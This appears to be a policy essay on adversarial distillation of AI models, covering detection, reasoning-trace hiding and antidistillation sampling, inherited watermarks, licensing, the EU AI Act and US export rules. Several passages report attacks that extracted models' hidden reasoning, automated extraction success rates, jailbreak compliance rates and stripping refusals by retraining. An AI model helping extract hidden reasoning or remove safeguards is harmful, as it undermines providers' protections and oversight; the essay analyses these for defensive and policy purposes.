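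Detection also reduces customers' privacy somewhat, because a person or program has to examine their queries. Many businesses use proprietary models through a cloud company for this reason. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours strong action. This may also prevent the developer from seeing a campaign that runs through Amazon.

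Identity checks make signing up harder for legitimate users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine students, researchers and founders now face stricter checks as a result. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

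Regional bans also help make distillation harder to detect. CNAS describes a commercial market, much of it routed through Hong Kong and Singapore, that resells access to Chinese customers who cannot buy it directly. The leading reseller of Claude had completed over 50,000 transactions, and another reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses. Most of these customers want help with programming or translation, and their requests make the distillers' requests harder to spot. Lifting the ban, however, would let distillers sign up without a reseller.

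When a campaign to copy a model is spread over OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, each company sees only part of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have therefore begun to exchange information, as Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports. CNAS suggests sharing hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies can check whether their codes match without showing each other the text, though with a simple hash, even a slight change of wording prevents a match. CNAS also reports that doubts about competition and privacy law slow such exchanges. If one provider wrongly flags a customer, other providers could repeat the mistake.

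### Hiding or altering the reasoning

OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning traces because the exact traces make such good training data. It can avoid storing the traces itself by giving a customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. In early July 2026, independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and got models to reveal their hidden reasoning. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses, and Tom's Hardware reports that the same attacks no longer worked after the companies responded.

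In its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI ties each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after that message. A developer who edits a conversation for an innocent purpose, such as correcting a mistake, also loses this reasoning, and the model presumably has to redo some of it.

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the traces at all. He argues that users pay for the tokens and need to read them when an agent is working on its own, because the reasoning is often the first sign that something has gone wrong. He concedes that a trace does not always reliably describe what the model is doing. A summary can help users notice some problems, but it may leave out the step that would have worried them.

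A provider could instead show the reasoning after altering it to make it worse as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a way to do this. At each step the teacher has a score for every possible next token. The method adds a second score for how much the token would harm a student that trained on it, which it estimates with a small stand-in student:

adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × estimated harm to the student

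The teacher then picks from tokens that are still plausible but less useful to someone copying the model. A larger λ gives more protection and stranger text. Students trained on the altered traces did clearly worse than those trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. But *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method could produce malformed fragments and reasoning that switches between languages, sometimes reaching a correct answer by an incoherent route. For a user who wanted to check the reasoning, such a trace would be no better than a hidden one. Gentler methods protect less. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) cites one, DOGe, that left the teacher's reasoning intact but cut the student's performance by only 4.38 per cent.

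Most of these tests end when the student finishes learning from the teacher. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that look effective at that point fail once the copier trains the student further.

### Marks that a student inherits

A provider can also watermark its answers so that it can detect models trained on them. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before the model writes each token, and the provider makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. The division changes with the preceding text, so readers don't notice the watermark. Anyone with the key can detect it by counting how often a text uses the favoured half.

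A student that trains on enough marked text picks up the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this radioactivity. The paper found it hard, in realistic conditions, to show that a student had trained on a model's unmarked text, but possible to show it with high confidence when the text carried a watermark. The simplest test compares the count with chance. If a student makes n predictions, then

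z = (number in the favoured half − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

An unmarked model should choose about 5,000 favoured tokens in 10,000, and chance will usually move the count by no more than 50 or 100. If the student chooses 5,200, z is 4. Chance would produce a count that high about once in 30,000 tests, and a count of 5,300 about once in a billion. With plenty of text, a tester can therefore detect a preference far too weak for any reader to see.

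*TextSeal* (2026) shows how to run such a test when the student's weights are available. At each point in the original marked text, the tester gives the student the preceding text and records the token it predicts as most likely to come next. If a word sequence appears twice, only the first appearance counts, because the student could copy the second from the text it was given. A provider that suspects a campaign can use its records of what it sent to the suspicious accounts, and Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights. If the student is itself available only as a service, *Watermark Basins* (2026) proposes a test that uses only the student's answers.

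CNAS notes that distillers use a strong model not only for its text but also to clean their data or score a student model's work, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a watermark can reach the student through these scores. The evaluator gives slightly higher scores to certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem, and a student trained on the scores acquires the same preferences.

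Marks have weaknesses. In that experiment, further training weakened the mark but left it detectable, and deliberate removal weakened it more. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) notes that targeted removal of a watermark from text requires knowing its type, which gives providers a reason to keep the details secret. A mark also shows only that marked text reached the student, not how it got there. People publish a great deal of text written by chat models, so a developer that collects web pages could pick up a faint mark without opening an account. The test also comes too late to prevent copying, since the student must already exist before it can be tested.

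In August 2026, Anthropic published an explanation of a text watermark in Claude. It had based its accusations in February on account data instead, which outsiders cannot check. A published watermark test on Moonshot's weights would be much stronger evidence, although others could fully verify it only with the key.

### OpenAI's teacher-student study

Hiding the reasoning inconveniences users, so it matters how much a copier loses by having only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment that tested this. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from what a user normally sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the stronger model's use of tools. The other had the exact reasoning.

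After supervised fine-tuning, the student model trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than the one trained on summaries. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning. After that, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student trained on the exact reasoning did better only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the result more favourably, reporting that the advantage of exact reasoning persisted with larger amounts of computation.

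OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. That seems right for a copier who stops after fine-tuning, and perhaps for one who can run long computations on each problem, as a state might. For other copiers, the results suggest that protecting the reasoning does not limit the transfer. Perhaps reinforcement learning lets a student model develop its own way of reasoning, so the teacher's exact steps matter less. Javaheri and colleagues' finding about further training is consistent with this explanation.

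The experiment also compares two students of the same teacher, so it measures how much the exact reasoning adds to the visible outputs but not how much a student gains from the visible outputs alone. If a student gains a lot from the visible outputs alone, hiding the reasoning completely would still leave most of the problem in place.

OpenAI separately tested whether its new safeguards keep the reasoning hidden. Six attacking models tried to extract it and adapted their attempts to the responses they got.

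| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The s1 project used 1,000 traces. If the rate in the first row applied to each separate attempt, collecting that many would have taken about 1,850 attempts before and would take about 500,000 now. That many attempts would be far easier to detect, so a small leak need not matter much as long as the provider also watches for patterns. At the rate in the second row, 1,000 traces would take about 110,000 attempts, so a copier would use that route instead.

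The improvement is too large to be explained by ordinary testing error, but OpenAI chose the attacks, ran them and reported the result. Automated attackers may miss a trick that a patient person would find, and the July weaknesses were found partly because outside researchers looked for them. The test also doesn't cover someone who ignores the hidden reasoning and copies the model by training on its answers.

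### How much capability the requests moved

Nearly all the figures for the 2026 campaigns come from the targeted companies, which have an interest in the outcome and are the only ones with the account records. In its February post, for example, Anthropic used the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" for its claim about Moonshot. OpenAI also did not say how many of the extraction attempts had worked, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

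Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. The denial and the later accusations may both be true. Kimi K3 was already public in July, so requests that peaked on 24 and 25 July can have contributed little or nothing to it. Anthropic's February figures are more relevant to that model. Even so, a company could use millions of Claude's answers in one part of its training and still say it had not created the model by distillation.

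AI developers' accounts of distillation have some outside support. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of obtaining billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they are also involved in US competition with China. Together, these accounts make it likely that large-scale distillation took place, but they are weaker evidence of any one company's role, and weaker still of what it gained.

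The number of requests is a poor guide to how much a company gains from them. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that an equal share of the exchanges for each company would be larger than this "by orders of magnitude". That is an exaggeration, since an equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's dataset. The shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek had under 1 per cent of the exchanges. At the average length, that is roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset.

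Even a correct count of requests would not show how much the copied model improved. The s1 project got a substantial improvement from 1,000 well-chosen reasoning traces, while the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT gained little on general benchmarks however many conversations their makers added. Some of the traffic may not have been for training, since resellers mix in other customers' requests.

Measuring directly how much a model gains from distillation would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the companies' base models nor their data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't help much either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science and lag on abstract puzzles, which could be because they distilled the skills that are easiest to extract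 or because their developers focused on skills that customers pay for.

CNAS infers the benefit of distillation from the companies' behaviour. It argues that firms in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble if it did not help them, and cites Chinese researchers who have spoken of a reliance on shortcuts. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but a company might also distil to save a few months or the cost of human-written data. If distillation only makes catching up cheaper, stopping it would raise rivals' costs without making the original developer's lead much longer.

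### The case for allowing distillation

Distillation itself is ordinary practice, as even its opponents accept. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. OpenAI has offered business customers tools for it, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for Olmo 3. The American agencies called the method legitimate in the advisory that accused the six companies.

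One can argue that providers should generally allow customers to train other models on their models' outputs. A customer who has paid for an answer may learn from it, teach it to others or build a business on it, and it is not obvious why training a model should be different. The large developers trained their own models on other people's writing, much of it without asking. A ban on using outputs to build competing models lets today's leaders decide who may compete with them. It also hinders academic work, since researchers like the makers of Alpaca can study how instruction data affects a model much more cheaply when they can use a stronger model's outputs.

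Developers reply that a copier pays for the answers but not for the research that made them possible, so fewer companies would fund that research if everyone could copy the result. They also argue that the copy will lack the original model's safeguards. Some of the 2023 imitations did reproduce the original's caution, but a copier that collects only programming and cybersecurity answers won't collect many refusals.

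The dispute is partly about which distillation counts as adversarial. The Frontier Model Forum's definition depends on the provider's permission, so the same training run can be authorised or adversarial depending on a licence. CNAS counts distillation as adversarial only if it serves a foreign adversary or a company that adversary controls, which would exclude an American start-up that broke the same terms. Using false identities or stolen payment details is wrong on any view, and a provider can act against both without forbidding distillation. It could, for example, sell customers who identify themselves a licence to distil that excludes subjects such as cybersecurity. That would give honest developers a legal way to distil, though a company that Anthropic refuses to serve at all would still have a reason to use false accounts.

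## Using contracts, law and trade rules on copied models

Once a copy of a model runs on someone else's machines, the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. The developer can still sue, and a government can impose fines, licensing requirements or bans, but both need a person or company they can find. A single copy may involve the developer that trained the model, someone who modified it, a host that runs it for customers, a business that builds it into a product, and a private person with the file on a disk. Developers, hosts and businesses are usually identifiable and have assets and customers to lose. Modifiers often use pseudonyms, and nobody may know that the private person has the file.

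### Licences and terms of service

Many developers of open-weight models attach few conditions to them. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of Chinese models and 29 per cent of American ones carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Both licences let anyone use, change and sell a model, mainly on condition that they keep the original notices. Meta's stricter Llama licence bans a list of uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

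American courts can enforce open licences through copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled that a company that ignored the conditions of a free software licence could be infringing copyright. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never agreed to the licence. But the developer must hold a copyright in the model's weights, and no court appears to have decided whether it does. US law protects only works with a human author. A developer could argue that its staff chose the data and the training settings, and a defendant would answer that a program computed every number in the file. Meta's 2023 requests to remove LLaMA did not settle the question, because the websites complied and no judge had to rule.

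If model weights are not protected by copyright, a licence for them is only a contract, so it binds a company that accepted Meta's terms to get the file but not someone who got the same file from 4chan.

Authors whose work went into the training data may have a stronger claim against a host than the developer has. In November 2025, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. Both were first-instance rulings on different facts and under different laws. If the Munich view prevails, a rights holder could demand that a European host remove a model even if its developer was willing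 to let anyone have it.

OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights exist in its models' outputs, so OpenAI can hardly sue for copyright infringement when someone trains on them. Often the outputs may not be copyrighted at all, since a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work with no human author cannot be copyrighted.

That leaves the terms of service. Unauthorised distillation of a leading model breaks them, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* notes, but they bind only the account holder. LMSYS, for example, trained Vicuna on conversations that other people had posted. A claim might fail even against an account holder. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims based on terms that forbade collecting public posts, because X was using those terms to create something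 like a private copyright. A distiller could make a similar argument about model answers that nobody owns.

Two other American cases are more useful to developers. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could amount to taking a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. Sending a chat model millions of requests through false accounts looks similar, although the model generates its answers rather than retrieving them from a secret table. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a judge in Delaware ruled that Ross could not train a rival legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries without permission. But human editors had written those summaries, and Thomson Reuters owned the copyright. Neither case involved training one chat model on another, and no published decision appears to have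 settled whether that is lawful.

A developer that won a lawsuit over a copied model would still have to enforce the judgment. A California court can order an American start-up to pay damages and stop selling the copy. It has much less power over a company in Beijing that accessed the original model through a reseller's accounts, and none over people who have already downloaded the copy.

### Showing that one model derives from another

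Any such claim requires evidence that the accused model came from the original. In June 2024, the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-V, a model that reads images, accused three authors of a model called Llama3-V of copying theirs. Llama3-V could read characters on ancient bamboo strips that the Chinese team had scanned and labelled but had not published, and it made mistakes similar to MiniCPM-V's. Two of the authors apologised and withdrew the model. A developer can prepare such evidence in advance by training its model on a few private facts that no independently trained model should be able to reproduce.

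When both sets of weights are available, a tester can compare them directly. Stanford researchers described one way in 2025. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units whose order doesn't matter, since shuffling them together with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In two models trained separately from random starting weights, unit 5 of one has no special relation to unit 5 of the other. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and keeps the order. The tester therefore measures how similar the two models are unit by unit, shuffles the units of one model many times, and measures again after each shuffle:

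p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the real order) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 9,999 shuffles matches as well as the real order, two independent models would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving that result (p = 0.0001). Someone hiding a copy could shuffle its units before publishing it, but a tester can often match them to the original's units by comparing what they respond to.

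This test cannot detect distillation, because a student model has its own starting weights. Tests for inherited watermarks are better suited to detecting it. Proof that one model descends from another also doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, because the developer may have allowed copying by releasing the original under an MIT licence.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company or person that develops a model and places it on the European market. Giving a model away counts as placing it on the market, and so does uploading it to a public site such as Hugging Face. Moonshot is therefore the provider of Kimi K3 in Europe, although it is based in Beijing. Hugging Face does not become the provider by storing the file.

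The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Duty | Proprietary model | Model under a free and open licence | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
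|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model | No | No | Yes |

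A model needs more than open weights to qualify for the exemptions in the third column. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require a licence that lets people use, change and share the model without payment or significant restrictions, and the developer must also publish information about the model's architecture and use. A ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users disqualifies a model. Llama's 700-million-user clause therefore rules it out, while the MIT licence qualifies.

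The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and may need to, because a fixed threshold covers fewer capable models as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Kimi K2.5 was among the best open-weight models when it came out, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold.

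Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, based on Epoch's estimate. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The new provider is responsible only for the changes it made.

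Small fine-tuning runs fall far below the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 chip-hours, while a third of its base model's pretraining time would have been about 27,500. Removing a model's refusals can take even less. The rule therefore covers companies that retrain a model on a large scale, but almost no one who strips out safeguards and posts the result.

A developer can try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe, as Meta did when it withheld rights to Llama 4's image-reading models from companies based there. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, that second company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines, so the Commission can hold it responsible. The Commission has no similar recourse against a private person, because the Act's duties for users don't cover purely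 personal use.

The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. That could end access to a hosted model across Europe in a day, but for a model with open weights it would remove only the official download.

### American rules on model weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, test models and prepare to act if the risks grew.

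Six months later, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required an export licence for model weights, but only those of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exclusion of published weights, which left most open development outside the rule. The exclusion had a practical reason, since a licence cannot keep foreigners from getting a file that anyone can download. Few closed models would have met the threshold, and Epoch's speculative estimate puts even GPT-5 below it.

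The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Because the text stayed in the regulations, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warned in July 2026 that the government could revive the control on weights without notice. BIS removed the text in November 2026 (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

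The government can still act against a single company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. An unpublished letter was enough because one American company controlled all access to the models, and the same letter about Kimi K3 would have had no comparable effect.

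A rule requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. That holding may not cover model weights, because people can't read billions of weights the way they read source code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

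US policy is currently less demanding of open-weight models than of proprietary ones. In August 2026, the White House was preparing a voluntary scheme to check the hacking abilities of advanced models. Three people familiar with the scheme said it would not cover open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The framework was not yet public, so this claim rests on anonymous accounts. The exemption would be odd if the aim is to find dangerous abilities in time, because developers cannot correct copies of a model once it is published.

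### Measures in autumn 2026

US policymakers then turned to Chinese models and the chips used to train them. News reports often discussed binding rules and proposals together, so the table separates them as of early December.

| Measure | Status | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from data centres abroad | In force since 19 November | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators |
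| Licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | In force since 19 November, with exceptions for US-owned companies | Chip suppliers |
| Trade restrictions on the data-centre company Megaspeed and six others in South-East Asia | Adopted on 23 November | Those companies and their suppliers |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | In force; made public in October | Federal agencies |
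| Sanctions for distillation | Proposed | Chinese and Russian developers |
| Public disclosure of Chinese model use | Under discussion | American businesses |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Recommended | Agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators |
| Permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or remote access to them | Proposed for the annual defence bill | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators |

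Representative Bill Huizenga's distillation bill, proposed in April, would have the government identify offenders and consider adding them to a trade blacklist or using emergency economic powers against them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible. By late November, officials had not punished any Chinese AI company, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a letter that called distillation a normal technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying (CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*). OpenAI signed a few days later, although it was a target of the copying.

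The disclosure plan would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use a Chinese model. The recommended ban comes from a November report by two House committees, issued after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. The report makes 12 nonbinding recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse.

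### The limit on rented chips

American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many rented them in other countries. The November rule requires a licence when a data centre gives a company based in China, or owned by one there, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this for each chip:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

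An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar figure, 750. Data centres that share a workload count together, so splitting a training run between them would not avoid the rule. Operators that already provided this much computing have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

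A rough calculation shows what a company could do just below the limit. If each of 750 H100s achieves 40 per cent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision used for training, together they perform about 2.6 × 10²² a day. At that rate:

- Pretraining a model like Kimi K2.5 would take about seven months, and one like GPT-5 about seven years.
- Fine-tuning on 800,000 reasoning traces, as DeepSeek did with its distilled Qwen model, would take about seven hours.

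The rule therefore seriously hinders pretraining a frontier model but barely hinders distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expected defences against distillation to slow smaller updates first, and the limits on computing to have a major effect on large pretraining runs.

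Early reports support him, but they rely on anonymous sources. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could push it into 2027 (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. But Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in the same month. It has 750 billion weights, and Zhipu claims it performs like models three or four times as large. Several Chinese developers are also learning to train on Huawei's chips, which the rented-chip rule does not cover.

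Enforcement depends on data centres knowing their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a chip supplier must ask whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The supplier needs a licence if it knows of a prohibited use or is aware that one is highly probable.

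The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it thought it needed the bill. BIS now maintains that its rules have barred the practice since 2023, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sceptical of this claim.

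### Controls on a model that is already abroad

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right points. Others disagree about what those points are. FDD (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, lists chips, the networks that connect them, advanced memory and technical know-how. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* considers chips less important in the long run than cloud services, APIs and identity checks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that chip controls limited Chinese companies' computing power without stopping DeepSeek from building competitive models.

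Kimi K3 is a good test of this argument because copies of its weights were already abroad when the chip rule took effect. Anyone could download them from 27 July 2026, almost four months before the rule.

The rule can delay Moonshot's next model but has almost no effect on Kimi K3. Running K3 at 4 bits per weight takes around 20 H100s, under 3 per cent of the limit, so even a Chinese company could rent enough chips abroad to run it without a licence.

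Hosts matter more because few people own 20 data-centre chips. Most users of Kimi K3 therefore depend on a company that runs the model or rents out the machines. If the United States banned American companies from hosting it, casual users there would probably switch to something else. Determined users could use a host in another country or rent ordinary cloud machines and load the model themselves. A hosting ban would be even less effective against models small enough to run on a laptop.

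Large businesses are the easiest to influence. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. The company told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. No law required this, and a disclosure rule or a ban on federal contractors would push more companies to do the same.

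| Who has Kimi K3 | What can reach them | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | The EU's duties; chip limits; sanctions, if adopted | Slower or more careful future releases |
| A modifier | EU duties, after very large modifications | None for most modifiers |
| A host | National bans or liability, if adopted | Less convenient access in that country |
| A business user | Federal purchasing rules; disclosure, if adopted | Fewer large companies using it |
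| A private person with the file | Criminal law, if they use it for a crime | None until they attract attention |

Whether these controls work depends on their purpose. If a government wants to keep sensitive data away from Chinese models, or reduce its economy's dependence on them, then businesses and hosts are the right targets, and it doesn't matter much if a hobbyist keeps a copy. If it wants to stop criminals from attacking hospitals, they are poor targets, because businesses like Airbnb, which use models for customer service, don't carry out those attacks. Just Security similarly objects that export controls on open models would end open access but do little about misuse at home. Its *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes safety tests that every model, Chinese or American, must pass before companies can offer it on the market. That would treat developers alike, though someone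 with a copy of a failed model could keep using it.

The Chinese government could restrict access to future models before they are released. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, including a ban on publishing their most advanced models. In October, China proposed new export controls. Thorbecke interprets them in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* as a sign that Beijing wants the option of closing access, not that it has decided to do so. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

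### Competing instead of restricting

American companies choose Chinese open-weight models partly because they are cheap. The House report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). That figure doesn't represent all American use, because it excludes companies that run models on their own machines and because OpenRouter's customers shop around for models.

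The House report therefore also recommends a national open-weight programme. The programme would offer American developers public computing power and shared testing. They would also get lawful access to the strongest proprietary models for training, which Uren describes as domestic distillation. Federal agencies would buy the resulting models. Uren supports the programme but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to object.

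The large developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, would grant it to companies on the condition that they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Predictability is central to the proposal because American companies have released such models only occasionally, and a business can't plan around a model that may never have a successor.

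The plan has an advantage over restriction because it gives companies that stop using Chinese models an alternative. It could also help defenders. During the July attack on Hugging Face, the safeguards on proprietary models blocked the company's requests, so its staff finished analysing the attack with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. A comparable American model would have worked just as well, and the best American open-weight models are only a few months behind.

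Security is a weaker argument for the plan than it first appears. The institute cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. This difference matters to a company whose customers might misuse its chatbot, but much less when an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can retrain an American model to comply too. The institute also acknowledges nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state planted a hidden fault in a model.

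The hardest part is choosing what to release. A model has to be good enough to win customers from Kimi, safe enough to publish, and not so advanced that it gives away its developer's main product. The institute thinks such models exist but accepts that the range is narrow. It may be narrowest in programming, where customers want the strongest models and the same skills help attackers find software flaws. If a model fails its evaluation, the developer must either miss the promised date or release something weaker, and businesses again can't be sure what they will get. Evaluators under pressure to keep to the schedule may pass a model they should have stopped. Congress could not withdraw a model after its release, even if it repealed the antitrust protection.
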